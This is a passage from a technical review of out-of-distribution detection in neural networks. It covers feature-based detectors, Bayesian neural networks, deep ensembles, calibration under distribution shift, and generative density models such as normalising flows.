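Lee and Kang measured how much of the benefit of OOD examples remains when the OOD dataset changes. Without retraining the classifiers, they fitted a linear rule to the features of in-distribution and OOD images. They first fitted the rule on half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half. They then fitted it on several OOD datasets and tested it on a different one. Average AUROC fell from 0.989 in the first setup to 0.917 in the second for ImageNet classifiers, and from 0.945 to 0.747 for CIFAR-100 classifiers. On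 the same tests, a score fitted without any OOD data reached 0.891 for ImageNet and 0.808 for CIFAR-100, so for CIFAR-100 the rule fitted on other OOD datasets performed worse than a score that used none.

The rule had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Adding more datasets to the fit narrowed the gap but did not close it. The common practice of tuning a single constant on the validation set that OpenOOD provides for this purpose caused no such inflation.

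### The argument that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty from OOD uncertainty, and argue that better formulas cannot fix detectors that rely on one network's outputs or features. Output scores measure only label uncertainty, and feature distances measure only whether an input has unusual features. Training a network only on the known classes does not require it to represent where an input comes from.

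Their simplest demonstration uses a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. A network can separate cats from vehicles without any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks classified many dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks.

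To show that the problem also occurs outside toy examples, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for four ImageNet networks. This was a linear classifier given the features of both ordinary and OOD images, with labels saying which were which. No practical detector has that information, yet the oracle still could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder OOD sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on those features. That does not strictly follow, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better. In Lee and Kang's experiments, however, a small neural network fitted to ImageNet features did only slightly better than a linear rule, at 0.991 against 0.989.

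A second source of error is that most feature directions are irrelevant to any given OOD set. Li and colleagues computed the main directions of variation in the combined ordinary and OOD features, kept the best 32, 64, 128 or 256, and recomputed the Mahalanobis distance. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions depend on the OOD set. The 32 that helped most with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes outside ImageNet's thousand, worsened the detection of textures and iNaturalist plants. The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to find the useful directions from the training data alone, but for vision transformers it gave little or no improvement over the plain version.

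The output scores confused familiar and unfamiliar inputs in both directions. They separated ordinary photographs with several applicable labels from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary photographs, and every output score was close to chance at telling the two apart. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, an MSP threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on its own test data, but at least 95% of the examples from another dataset, made from image captions, passed as familiar. That dataset poses the same task with the same three labels, so failing to detect the change of source does not necessarily mean failing to detect errors.

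Li and colleagues also examined several proposed remedies:

- Adding a feature score to an output score helped on textures but gave no consistent benefit on the other sets.
- Larger networks with more training data did better, but slowly. For the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5%, and practical detectors did worse than the oracle.
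- Ensembles and Bayesian methods represent uncertainty about the network's parameters, and that uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. When they applied a Bayesian last layer to fixed features, OOD detection became worse with more data and approached that of a single network.

The objection to Bayesian methods and ensembles is weaker than the others. Enough data from anywhere can determine all the parameters of a linear layer on fixed features, but in a more flexible network, uncertainty about an aeroplane can remain no matter how many images of pets it trains on, as in Young's case of places A and B.

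Other work supports the distinction between information that is present and information that a detector can find. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, recorded how a network's features move when parts of the network are switched off. In 19 test settings, a linear rule with access to the correct OOD labels separated OOD inputs from ordinary ones with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted only to ordinary data matched the linear rule's performance.

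### What recent detectors achieve

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that detection on standard benchmarks has improved a great deal. OpenOOD's near-OOD sets for ImageNet are SSB-hard and NINCO, which both contain photographs of other classes. The best method in the 2023 comparison averaged 0.78 on these two sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, with 21 detectors and reported the best result for each dataset. The middle column gives the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images.

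| OOD set | OOD images that pass | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| Textures | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

These figures somewhat overstate detection performance, because a user does not know in advance which of the 21 detectors will suit the inputs. EVA02-L was also trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, a larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Li and colleagues found that detection jumped suddenly for networks trained this way, and attributed the jump to their having already learned the supposedly new classes. The full Textures set biases the figures in the opposite direction, because it contains some objects that belong to ImageNet classes, and a detector is penalised for accepting them.

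Fi-ImageNet-1k shows how much the choice of test images matters. Rozumnyi and colleagues built it from 655 photographs in ImageNet's own validation set that, on careful inspection, showed something outside the thousand classes. One was a Denison barb labelled "electric ray". Across eight supervised networks, the lowest share of these images accepted as familiar was 64.4%. The images make up 1.3% of a carefully collected dataset, so they are a fair sample of the unfamiliar inputs that go unnoticed in practice, even if they are unusually hard because they had already fooled human labellers.

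Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested networks that match images with text, adding names of things outside the thousand classes as alternatives. When a language model generated the names by listing close relatives of each class, the best network still let through 51% of the images. When it received the correct names, the figure fell to 6%. The features therefore contained the necessary information, but the network lacked knowledge of what to look for. Lee and Kang's results on ImageNet suggest the same. For strong networks, not knowing which features matter thus seems to be a larger problem than lacking suitable features, the other problem Li and colleagues describe.

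Several recent detectors use additional information from inside the network. A convolutional network usually obtains its final features by averaging each activation over the whole image, which discards the peaks and the spread. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) computes the peak or the spread behind each feature, adds up these values and multiplies an existing score by the sum. Combined with ReAct, which clips unusually high activations, this gave ResNet-50 an average AUROC on four common OOD sets of 0.959 with the peaks and 0.960 with the spread, compared with 0.933 for ReAct alone and 0.871 for the energy score. The same procedure with the ordinary averages reached 0.962, so the gain on ImageNet did not depend on the discarded information. For a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, the peaks did better than the averages (0.976 against 0.964). On the harder task of telling CIFAR-10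 from CIFAR-100, *Catalyst* improved only marginally on earlier methods.

Earlier layers give mixed results. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, found that single intermediate layers rarely beat the last one. Averaging the scores of several layers helped with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, but made almost no difference for vision transformers trained on labels. For one version of CLIP, the average AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.935. Most of the gain came from textures, where AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.948. On one set of scenes, it fell from 0.926 to 0.897. The best combination of layers changed with the training dataset. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, report improvements of up to 4.41% in AUROC from comparing inputs with class averages at several depths. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot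 OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) found that early layers, which respond to fine texture, gave the strongest signal for microscope images of tissue.

Most methods still detect unfamiliar classes less well when they resemble known ones. A detector from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reaches 0.967 on textures and 0.842 on NINCO. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it detects handwritten digits almost perfectly but reaches only 0.842 on CIFAR-10. But far-OOD sets are not always easier. *AOE* (2026) reports that MSP on CIFAR-100 has an average AUROC of 0.803 for near-OOD sets and 0.778 for far-OOD sets.

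### Cases that the benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can label familiar inputs as unfamiliar. Balachandran traced an AUROC of 0.326 on a collection of scanned documents to this error. The network had trained on the class labelled "OOD", and examples of that class were still among the ordinary data used to fit the detector. After he removed the class and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. He then checked 24 pairs of standard datasets for signs of the same mistake. The check flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, which he attributes to the pair's difficulty.

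The more serious limitation is the choice of familiar data. ImageNet and the CIFAR sets cover many kinds of object and scene, so networks trained on them need varied features. In a hospital or a factory, all the training images may come from one kind of device. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested eight such collections, using a second network as the classifier's teacher. When the teacher was used directly as a detector, its FPR@95 was 1% for images from other domains but 81% for new classes from the same domain. The paper describes detecting these new classes as a largely unsolved task that OpenOOD under-represents. OpenOOD also averages over all ordinary photographs, so ambiguous ones have little effect on the result.

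Detecting unfamiliar images may not help avoid wrong predictions, because an image from a different scanner can be unfamiliar and still get the right label. In the ultrasound study, Wong and colleagues used each network's uncertainty to decide when the anatomy classifier should abstain. The scanner classifiers had been the best at detecting images from other sites, but their uncertainty was a worse guide to when to abstain than that of the anatomy classifiers.

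## What do Bayesian methods and ensembles add?

Detectors that use the outputs or features of one trained network ignore the many other networks that would have fitted the same training data. Two networks may label every training photograph of a cat or dog correctly and still give opposite labels to an aeroplane, because the training data does not determine how to label one. Bayesian methods and ensembles are both attempts to measure this disagreement.

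### Prior, posterior and average

In a Bayesian neural network, each weight (a number that training adjusts) has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The distribution before training is the prior, p(w), often a bell curve centred on zero for every weight. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give the posterior:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The prediction for a new input x is an average over all settings of the weights, in proportion to their posterior probability:

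$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

Suppose there were only three possible settings, all equally probable beforehand, and they gave the training labels probabilities of 0.08, 0.02 and 0. Their posterior probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If the first setting gives a new photograph a 0.9 probability of "dog" and the second gives it 0.2, the averaged prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty works as before, except that each model is now weighted by its posterior probability.

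Ordinary training keeps only one point of this distribution, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Minimising the usual loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights is the same as finding the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior.

Nobody can compute the average exactly for a network with millions of weights, because both the average and p(D) are integrals over all possible weight settings. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) divides the approximations into those that draw samples from the posterior and those that fit a simpler distribution to it by optimisation.

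### Four approximations

The Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped distribution around a trained network's weights. The curvature of the negative log posterior determines the distribution's width in each direction. With a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a variance of 1/100, or a standard deviation of 0.1. If the data barely constrain a weight, the curvature in that direction is low, so the distribution is wide.

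The method needs no retraining, but the full matrix of curvatures for a million weights has a trillion entries. Practical versions simplify the matrix or treat only the last layer as uncertain. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) reports that predictions for the CIFAR-10 test images took 1.2 seconds with an ordinary network, 1.7 seconds with a last-layer approximation and 151 seconds with one that covered all layers. The method's main weakness is that it fits a distribution around one solution and leaves out all the others.

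Monte Carlo dropout is easier to implement. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training, running each input through the network many times, and using the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Fifty runs take fifty times as much computation as one, but training does not change.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell doubt that dropout approximates a posterior when the dropout rate is not tuned on the training data. Training on ten times as many photographs should make the posterior much narrower, but a network with a fixed dropout rate of one half still switches off half its units. They find it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights.

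Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions q(w), usually an independent bell curve for each weight, and trains its means and widths to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second keeps q close to the prior. Training takes only a few times more computation than usual, with two numbers to learn for each weight. But independent bell curves cannot represent correlations between weights. For example, if a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the two features are nearly equal in every training example, the data determine the sum w₁ + w₂ but barely constrain the difference w₁ − w₂. If each weight has a posterior standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.99, the difference has a standard deviation of 2.0, but the best independent approximation gives it 0.2. The difference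 affects the output when the two features are unequal, so the approximation is ten times too certain on these inputs, which are unlike the training data.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior itself. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and simulates its motion over a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. It then accepts or rejects the position where the particle stops. Given enough time, the samples follow the exact posterior, but this takes an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on 512 specialised processors for a small CIFAR-10 classifier. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step used the whole training set. The run needed as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in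 ordinary training.

### Confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues showed that a ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident as its input moves farther out along a ray. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that uncertainty about the weights prevents this in a binary classifier. A binary classifier needs only one logit, which the sigmoid function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) turns into a probability.

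If the weights follow a bell-shaped distribution, the logit for a given input has approximately a bell-shaped distribution too, with some mean m and variance v. The prediction is the average of σ over that distribution. This average has no exact formula, but σ(a) is close to the cumulative normal distribution Φ(a√(π/8)), whose average does. Converting the result back to a sigmoid gives

$$\text{confidence}\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

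With v = 0 this is the confidence of an ordinary network. Far along a ray, the last-layer features grow in proportion to a scale factor s. The mean logit is a weighted sum of the features, so it also grows in proportion to s. The variance is quadratic in the features and grows with s², so its square root keeps pace with the mean. In the simplest case, m and √v both equal s:

| s | Ordinary network | Averaged over weights |
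|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.804 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.829 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.831 |

The fraction approaches √(8/π), about 1.6, and the confidence levels off near 0.83 instead of reaching 1. Kristiadi and colleagues show that a distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to produce such a limit.

The limit may still be close to 1. If the mean logit grows twice as fast as its standard deviation, confidence levels off at 0.96, and if it grows ten times as fast, at 0.9999999. A wider prior lowers the limit but also reduces confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior's width to give high confidence on ordinary validation images and low confidence on noise, which helped their method somewhat in the later tests with noise.

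In one of these tests, the classifier had to separate two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes, and the unfamiliar inputs were noise images multiplied by 100. The ordinary network had an average confidence of 98.9% on the noise, and using its confidence to distinguish photographs from noise gave an AUROC of 0.11. A last-layer Laplace approximation lowered the average confidence on noise to 50.6% and raised the AUROC to 0.995. It also lowered average confidence on the photographs, from 96.3% to 76.4%, but the predicted labels stayed the same.

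The proof does not cover more than two classes, and experiments with ten classes gave mixed results. For CIFAR-10, the last-layer approximation detected noise scaled by 2,000 perfectly. For handwritten digits, its confidence on such noise was still 99.9% and its AUROC was 0.10, while an approximation over all layers reached an AUROC of 0.97. The benefit was small on realistic unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the AUROC rose from 0.958 to 0.964 for house numbers and from 0.919 to 0.927 for photographs of scenes. As with Rashid and colleagues' extra class, removing overconfidence far from the training data did little to help detect unfamiliar inputs at ordinary distances.

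### What an accurate posterior looks like

Izmailov and colleagues used HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less compute, because a method can do well on benchmarks without approximating the posterior closely. They did not propose HMC for practical use.

In a comparison of three separate HMC chains, a single chain captured nearly all the variety in predictions. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, several chains together varied little more than one chain alone. Although some individual weights stayed in different ranges in different chains, the variety within a single chain suggests that the posterior contains large connected regions of networks that fit the data but make different predictions. Cross-sections of these regions had complicated shapes that no single bell curve could match.

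Individual networks sampled from the posterior could be extremely confident. For some test images, some networks gave the correct label a probability of nearly 1 and others nearly 0, so their averaged predictions could be well calibrated even though the individual networks were not.

The table compares HMC with cheaper methods. The last column gives the distance, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), between each method's class probabilities and HMC's on ordinary test images. The entry for HMC compares one of its chains with the other two.

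| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.074 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.190 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.136 |

The ensemble came closer to HMC than variational inference did, even though many researchers regard ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative.

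Despite its accurate posterior, HMC was an unremarkable OOD detector. With 1 minus the highest averaged probability as the score, it had an AUROC of 0.857 for CIFAR-100 photographs and 0.881 for house numbers, while the ensemble had 0.853 on both. For two methods that need only one network, Izmailov and colleagues list 0.858 and 0.967 (ODIN) and 0.882 and 0.991 (Mahalanobis distance). The score used for HMC and the ensemble does not isolate epistemic uncertainty, so mutual information might have given a different result.

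### Why the average can be worse than one network

HMC was the most accurate method on ordinary images and the least accurate on corrupted ones, which have added noise, blur or fog but keep the same labels. Under the strongest pixelation, HMC's Bayesian average was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single MAP network.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains this using handwritten digits. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black (value 0) in every training example. The first layer of a fully connected network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weight of an always-black pixel has no effect on any training prediction, and the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for this weight is the same as the prior.

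Each sampled network thus has random weights at the edges. These do no harm until noise is added to a test image. Suppose 100 edge pixels rise from 0 to 0.5, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. Every first-layer unit then receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.5. In a linear model, averaging over networks would cancel these extra inputs, but ReLUs prevent this by passing positive sums and setting negative ones to zero. Ordinary training avoids the problem because the penalty on large weights pushes unused ones to zero, so noise at the edges has no effect.

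The argument also applies to combinations of pixels that stay constant across the training set. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data don't constrain the difference between their weights, so that difference keeps its prior distribution. In convolutional networks, the argument applies to combinations that stay constant across small patches. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed on MNIST that first-layer weights from HMC matched the prior in directions along which the training images hardly vary, whereas MAP weights were close to zero there. Adding noise in those directions harmed the Bayesian average but not the MAP network.

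One remedy is to give the first-layer weights a prior that is narrow in directions where the training images vary little. This raised accuracy under most corruptions to about the level of an ensemble, but the Bayesian average still did worse than MAP when the contrast changed.

The original posterior was not obviously wrong to leave these weights uncertain. The training data contain no information about the edges, and in another task a bright corner might change the label. People expect noise at the edge to be irrelevant because they know things about digits that the standard prior does not include. MAP training ignores the edges without any evidence that they are irrelevant, which happens to be right for digits.

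### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the training examples in a different random order. For classification, the ensemble averages the predicted probabilities. The original method also has an optional step, training on inputs altered slightly to raise the loss. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one, but they can train in parallel.

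For tasks with a numerical answer, each network m predicts a mean μ_m and a variance σ²_m, and training rewards it for giving the measured value a high probability. The ensemble's mean is the average μ̄, and its total variance is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

The first term is the measurement noise that the networks predict, and the second is the disagreement between their predictions. If three networks predict binding strengths of 5, 6 and 7 for a molecule, each with a variance of 0.25, the total variance is 0.25 + 0.67 = 0.92, most of which is epistemic.

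Older ensemble methods made their members differ by training each on a different random sample of the data. The usual kind of sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that using such samples made their networks worse. Random starting weights were enough to make the members differ, because a network's loss has many minima and training reaches different ones from different starts. *Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) found that networks saved at different moments of one training run made similar predictions, while networks from different starts had similar accuracy but disagreed on many more images.

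Far from the data, the confidence of an ensemble of two-class ReLU networks depends on how many of its members agree. Along almost any ray, each member's probability of "dog" approaches either 0 or 1, so the ensemble's average approaches the share of members whose probability approaches 1. If three out of five do, the average approaches 0.6, but if all five do, the ensemble is as overconfident as a single network.

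Ordinary ensembles also agree about the always-black pixels, because every member has pushed those weights to zero. Randomised priors restore the disagreement. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proposed adding to each trainable network g_m a second network p_m with random weights that never change:

$$f_m(x)=g_m(x)+\beta\,p_m(x)$$

Training adjusts g_m until the sum fits the data. Near the training examples, g_m learns to cancel the random part, but elsewhere it doesn't have to, so the members differ by an amount that depends on the constant β. A related method pulls each member's weights towards its own random starting point instead of towards zero. The weights of unused pixels then remain random, much as they do under HMC, so one would expect the same sensitivity to noise at the edges of a digit. Making members disagree wherever data are missing also makes them disagree to some extent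 about things that do not matter.

### Calibration under increasing shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout, variational inference and several other methods on images, text and advertising data. They made the test inputs gradually less like the training data, for instance by rotating digits further or adding stronger noise to photographs. Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method. Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary data gave good calibration there but fell behind as the shift grew. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five members were often enough. Variational inference was promising on small images but hard to apply to ImageNet.

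Izmailov and colleagues later tested HMC on the same 16 corruptions used in the comparison and found that it did worst, even though it was the most accurate approximation to the posterior. This is evidence against the view, encouraged by the earlier comparison, that methods do well under shift because they are more Bayesian.

Another explanation is that ensembles do well under shift because their members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this by measuring a prediction's uncertainty as U = 1 − Σp², summed over the classes. The ensemble's uncertainty then equals the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between their predictions. If one network outputs (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.1, 0.9), each has an uncertainty of 0.18. Their average prediction, (0.5, 0.5), has an uncertainty of 0.50,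 and the variance is the remaining 0.32.

Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But among images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the difference in disagreement between shifted and ordinary images shrank to at most a few percentage points. Disagreement rose under shift because the individual networks had become less certain, so it added little information about whether an image came from a shifted source.

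A larger single network also did about as well as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues found that one wider network had nearly the same average Brier score as an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, and that both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. Across many architectures, an ensemble's accuracy and calibration on shifted data matched those predicted for a single network with the same performance on ordinary data. Ensembles still did better than their own members, so they remain a convenient way to use several networks of moderate size.

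These results are narrower than the paper's title suggests. All the shifted test sets contained familiar classes, shown in new photographs collected in the same way, photographs from another source, or artificially corrupted photographs. The results do not show how useful disagreement between networks would be when a cat-dog classifier is given a picture of an aeroplane. The networks were also all classifiers, whose probabilities already reflect some uncertainty. A network that predicts only a binding strength outputs no such probabilities, so its disagreement with other networks may be the only available sign of uncertainty.

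### Small training sets

Uncertainty about the weights should matter most when data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained digit classifiers on 500 to 5,000 examples instead of the usual 60,000. They compared an ordinary network with a Bayesian one trained by variational inference, whose predictions they averaged over 500 samples of the weights. The unfamiliar inputs came from one collection of clothing pictures and three collections of other characters. The AUROCs below are averages over these four collections.

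| Training digits | Accuracy, ordinary / Bayesian | Entropy of ordinary network | Entropy of Bayesian average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% / 92.6% | 0.468 | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% / 95.2% | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% / 97.9% | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.953 |

With 500 digits, the ordinary network did slightly worse than chance at detection. The Bayesian network's advantage may come partly from classifying better, but with 5,000 digits the two networks were almost equally accurate and the Bayesian one was still much better at detection. Mutual information, the part of the uncertainty that should indicate unfamiliarity, did no better overall than the entropy of the averaged prediction, which also includes the rest of the uncertainty.

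The advantage was much smaller when Raina and Schmah started both networks from weights trained on ImageNet. For 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, entropy then gave an average AUROC of 0.905 for the ordinary network and 0.912 for the Bayesian one. The AUROC for mutual information fell to 0.687, and to 0.564 on textures. They attribute this drop to the simple bell-shaped prior in this experiment, since the digit classifier had a more flexible one. The highest logit, averaged over the sampled networks, worked best for the photographs, with an AUROC of 0.926.

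Izmailov and colleagues had found, by contrast, that Bayesian networks can be less accurate than MAP networks on very small training sets, because with few examples the data happen to be constant in more directions. The two findings are compatible, since Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy with HMC, while Raina and Schmah tuned their prior for the digits and scaled the term that keeps the weights near that prior to a tenth of its normal size. Raina and Schmah also included no ensemble, so we can't tell whether five ordinary networks would have done as well. Such comparisons are difficult in general because, as Manchingal (2025) notes in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, studies often report mutual information for Bayesian networks and variance for ensembles, which are not on the same scale.

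### Agreement on a wrong answer

If the true relationship between inputs and labels were a random draw from the prior, exact Bayesian predictions would be calibrated on average, however far the input lay from the training data. No one has such a prior for photographs or molecules. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that when the model's assumptions are wrong, even exact Bayesian averaging may not be reliable on data from a new source.

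Bayesian methods and ensembles measure disagreement among the functions that the prior, the architecture and the training data allow. Suppose all the dogs in a training set stand on grass and all the cats sit indoors. A rule based on green pixels and a rule based on the animal's shape both fit the data. If the posterior includes both rules, the prediction for a cat on grass will be uncertain, as it should be. But green is easier for a network to detect than shape. If the prior makes the shape rule very improbable, or if training finds the green rule from every random start, all the networks will confidently label the cat a dog.

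The same can happen with numerical predictions. If three networks predict binding strengths of 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 for a molecule whose measured strength is 5, their standard deviation is 0.08 and their average error is 3. Their disagreement does not reflect the error they share. Adding more networks of the same kind would make the estimate of the standard deviation more precise, but would not bring it closer to 3.

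Ensemble members with different architectures may share fewer errors, though they still learn from the same examples. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' meaningless images fooled three networks with different architectures at once.

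## Can density models or formal guarantees identify unfamiliar inputs?

Classifiers are trained to predict labels, and they detect unfamiliar inputs only as a by-product. In 1994, Bishop proposed a more direct approach, which is to fit a model of p(x), the probability density of the training inputs, and flag any input whose density is low. This approach needs no labels, so it avoids the objection Li and colleagues raised against detectors built on classifiers.

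Generative models, which can also produce new examples, estimate such densities in several ways. PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) reconstructs images from a compressed code and gives an approximate density. A normalising flow uses an invertible network f to turn an image x into a list of numbers of the same length, which should look like draws from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve in every dimension). With p_Z as the density of that Gaussian, the flow's density is

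$$p(x)=p_Z\big(f(x)\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second factor measures how much f stretches the space around x.

### Higher densities for the wrong images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow model, on one image collection and computed densities for another. They reported bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

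| Training set | Training images | Test images from the same set | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. This means the model gives a typical house number about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. PixelCNN and a VAE also gave house numbers the higher density, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models hardly changed the result. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest density of all. The failure occurs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density.

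Nalisnick and colleagues explain the gap by the variance of the pixels. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. For a restricted version of Glow, whose stretching factor is the same for every image, they approximated the difference in average log density as

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

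The three numbers are the differences in variance between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in each colour channel, with CIFAR-10 having the larger variance in all three. The α's depend on the trained parameters, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian. Since every term is a square times a positive number, the approximation gives SVHN the higher density whatever the network has learned. It also implies that making images greyer should raise their density, and greyer images did have higher density.

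Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined the layers of a flow in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. Each layer splits the pixels into two groups, often in a checkerboard pattern, and predicts one group from the other. It then subtracts the prediction and multiplies the remainder by a scale factor. A larger factor raises the density through the stretching term, but unless the remainder is small, it also lowers the density by moving the result away from the centre of the Gaussian. Images with predictable pixels therefore get high densities. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in almost any picture, so a flow trained on clothing can also predict the pixels of a handwritten digit. Large areas of one colour are the easiest to predict.

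The training objective doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the density at the training examples. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that one can move probability from elsewhere to any finite set of other images without changing the objective's value. Their flows learned to give house numbers a low density when explicitly trained to do so. But a flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces still gave house numbers about the same density as CIFAR-10.

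Replacing pixels with the features of an ImageNet classifier helped a good deal. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the AUROC rose from 0.06 to 0.73. But the detector then depends on a classifier's features, so feature collapse can again hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### The typical set

Even in a correct model, the inputs with the highest density may be ones that almost never occur. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the log density at distance r from the origin is a constant minus r²/2, so the density is highest at the origin. But the squared distance of a random sample is a sum of 3,072 squared draws that average 1 each, so samples lie near a radius of √3,072, or about 55.4. The standard deviation of the radius is only about 0.7, so nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58. At radius 55.4 the log density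 is 3,072/2 = 1,536 lower than at the origin, which makes the density at the origin e^1,536 times higher. Samples still almost never land near the origin, because the region around it has so little volume compared with the shell between radii 53 and 58.

The shell is this distribution's typical set, the set of inputs whose log density is close to the average. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that house numbers resemble the origin in this example: they have a high density under the CIFAR-10 model, yet the model never generates anything like them. Their test flags densities that are too high as well as those that are too low. For a batch of M images it computes

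$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-H\right|$$

where H is the average of −log p over the training set. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from held-out ordinary images, so that about 99% of ordinary batches pass.

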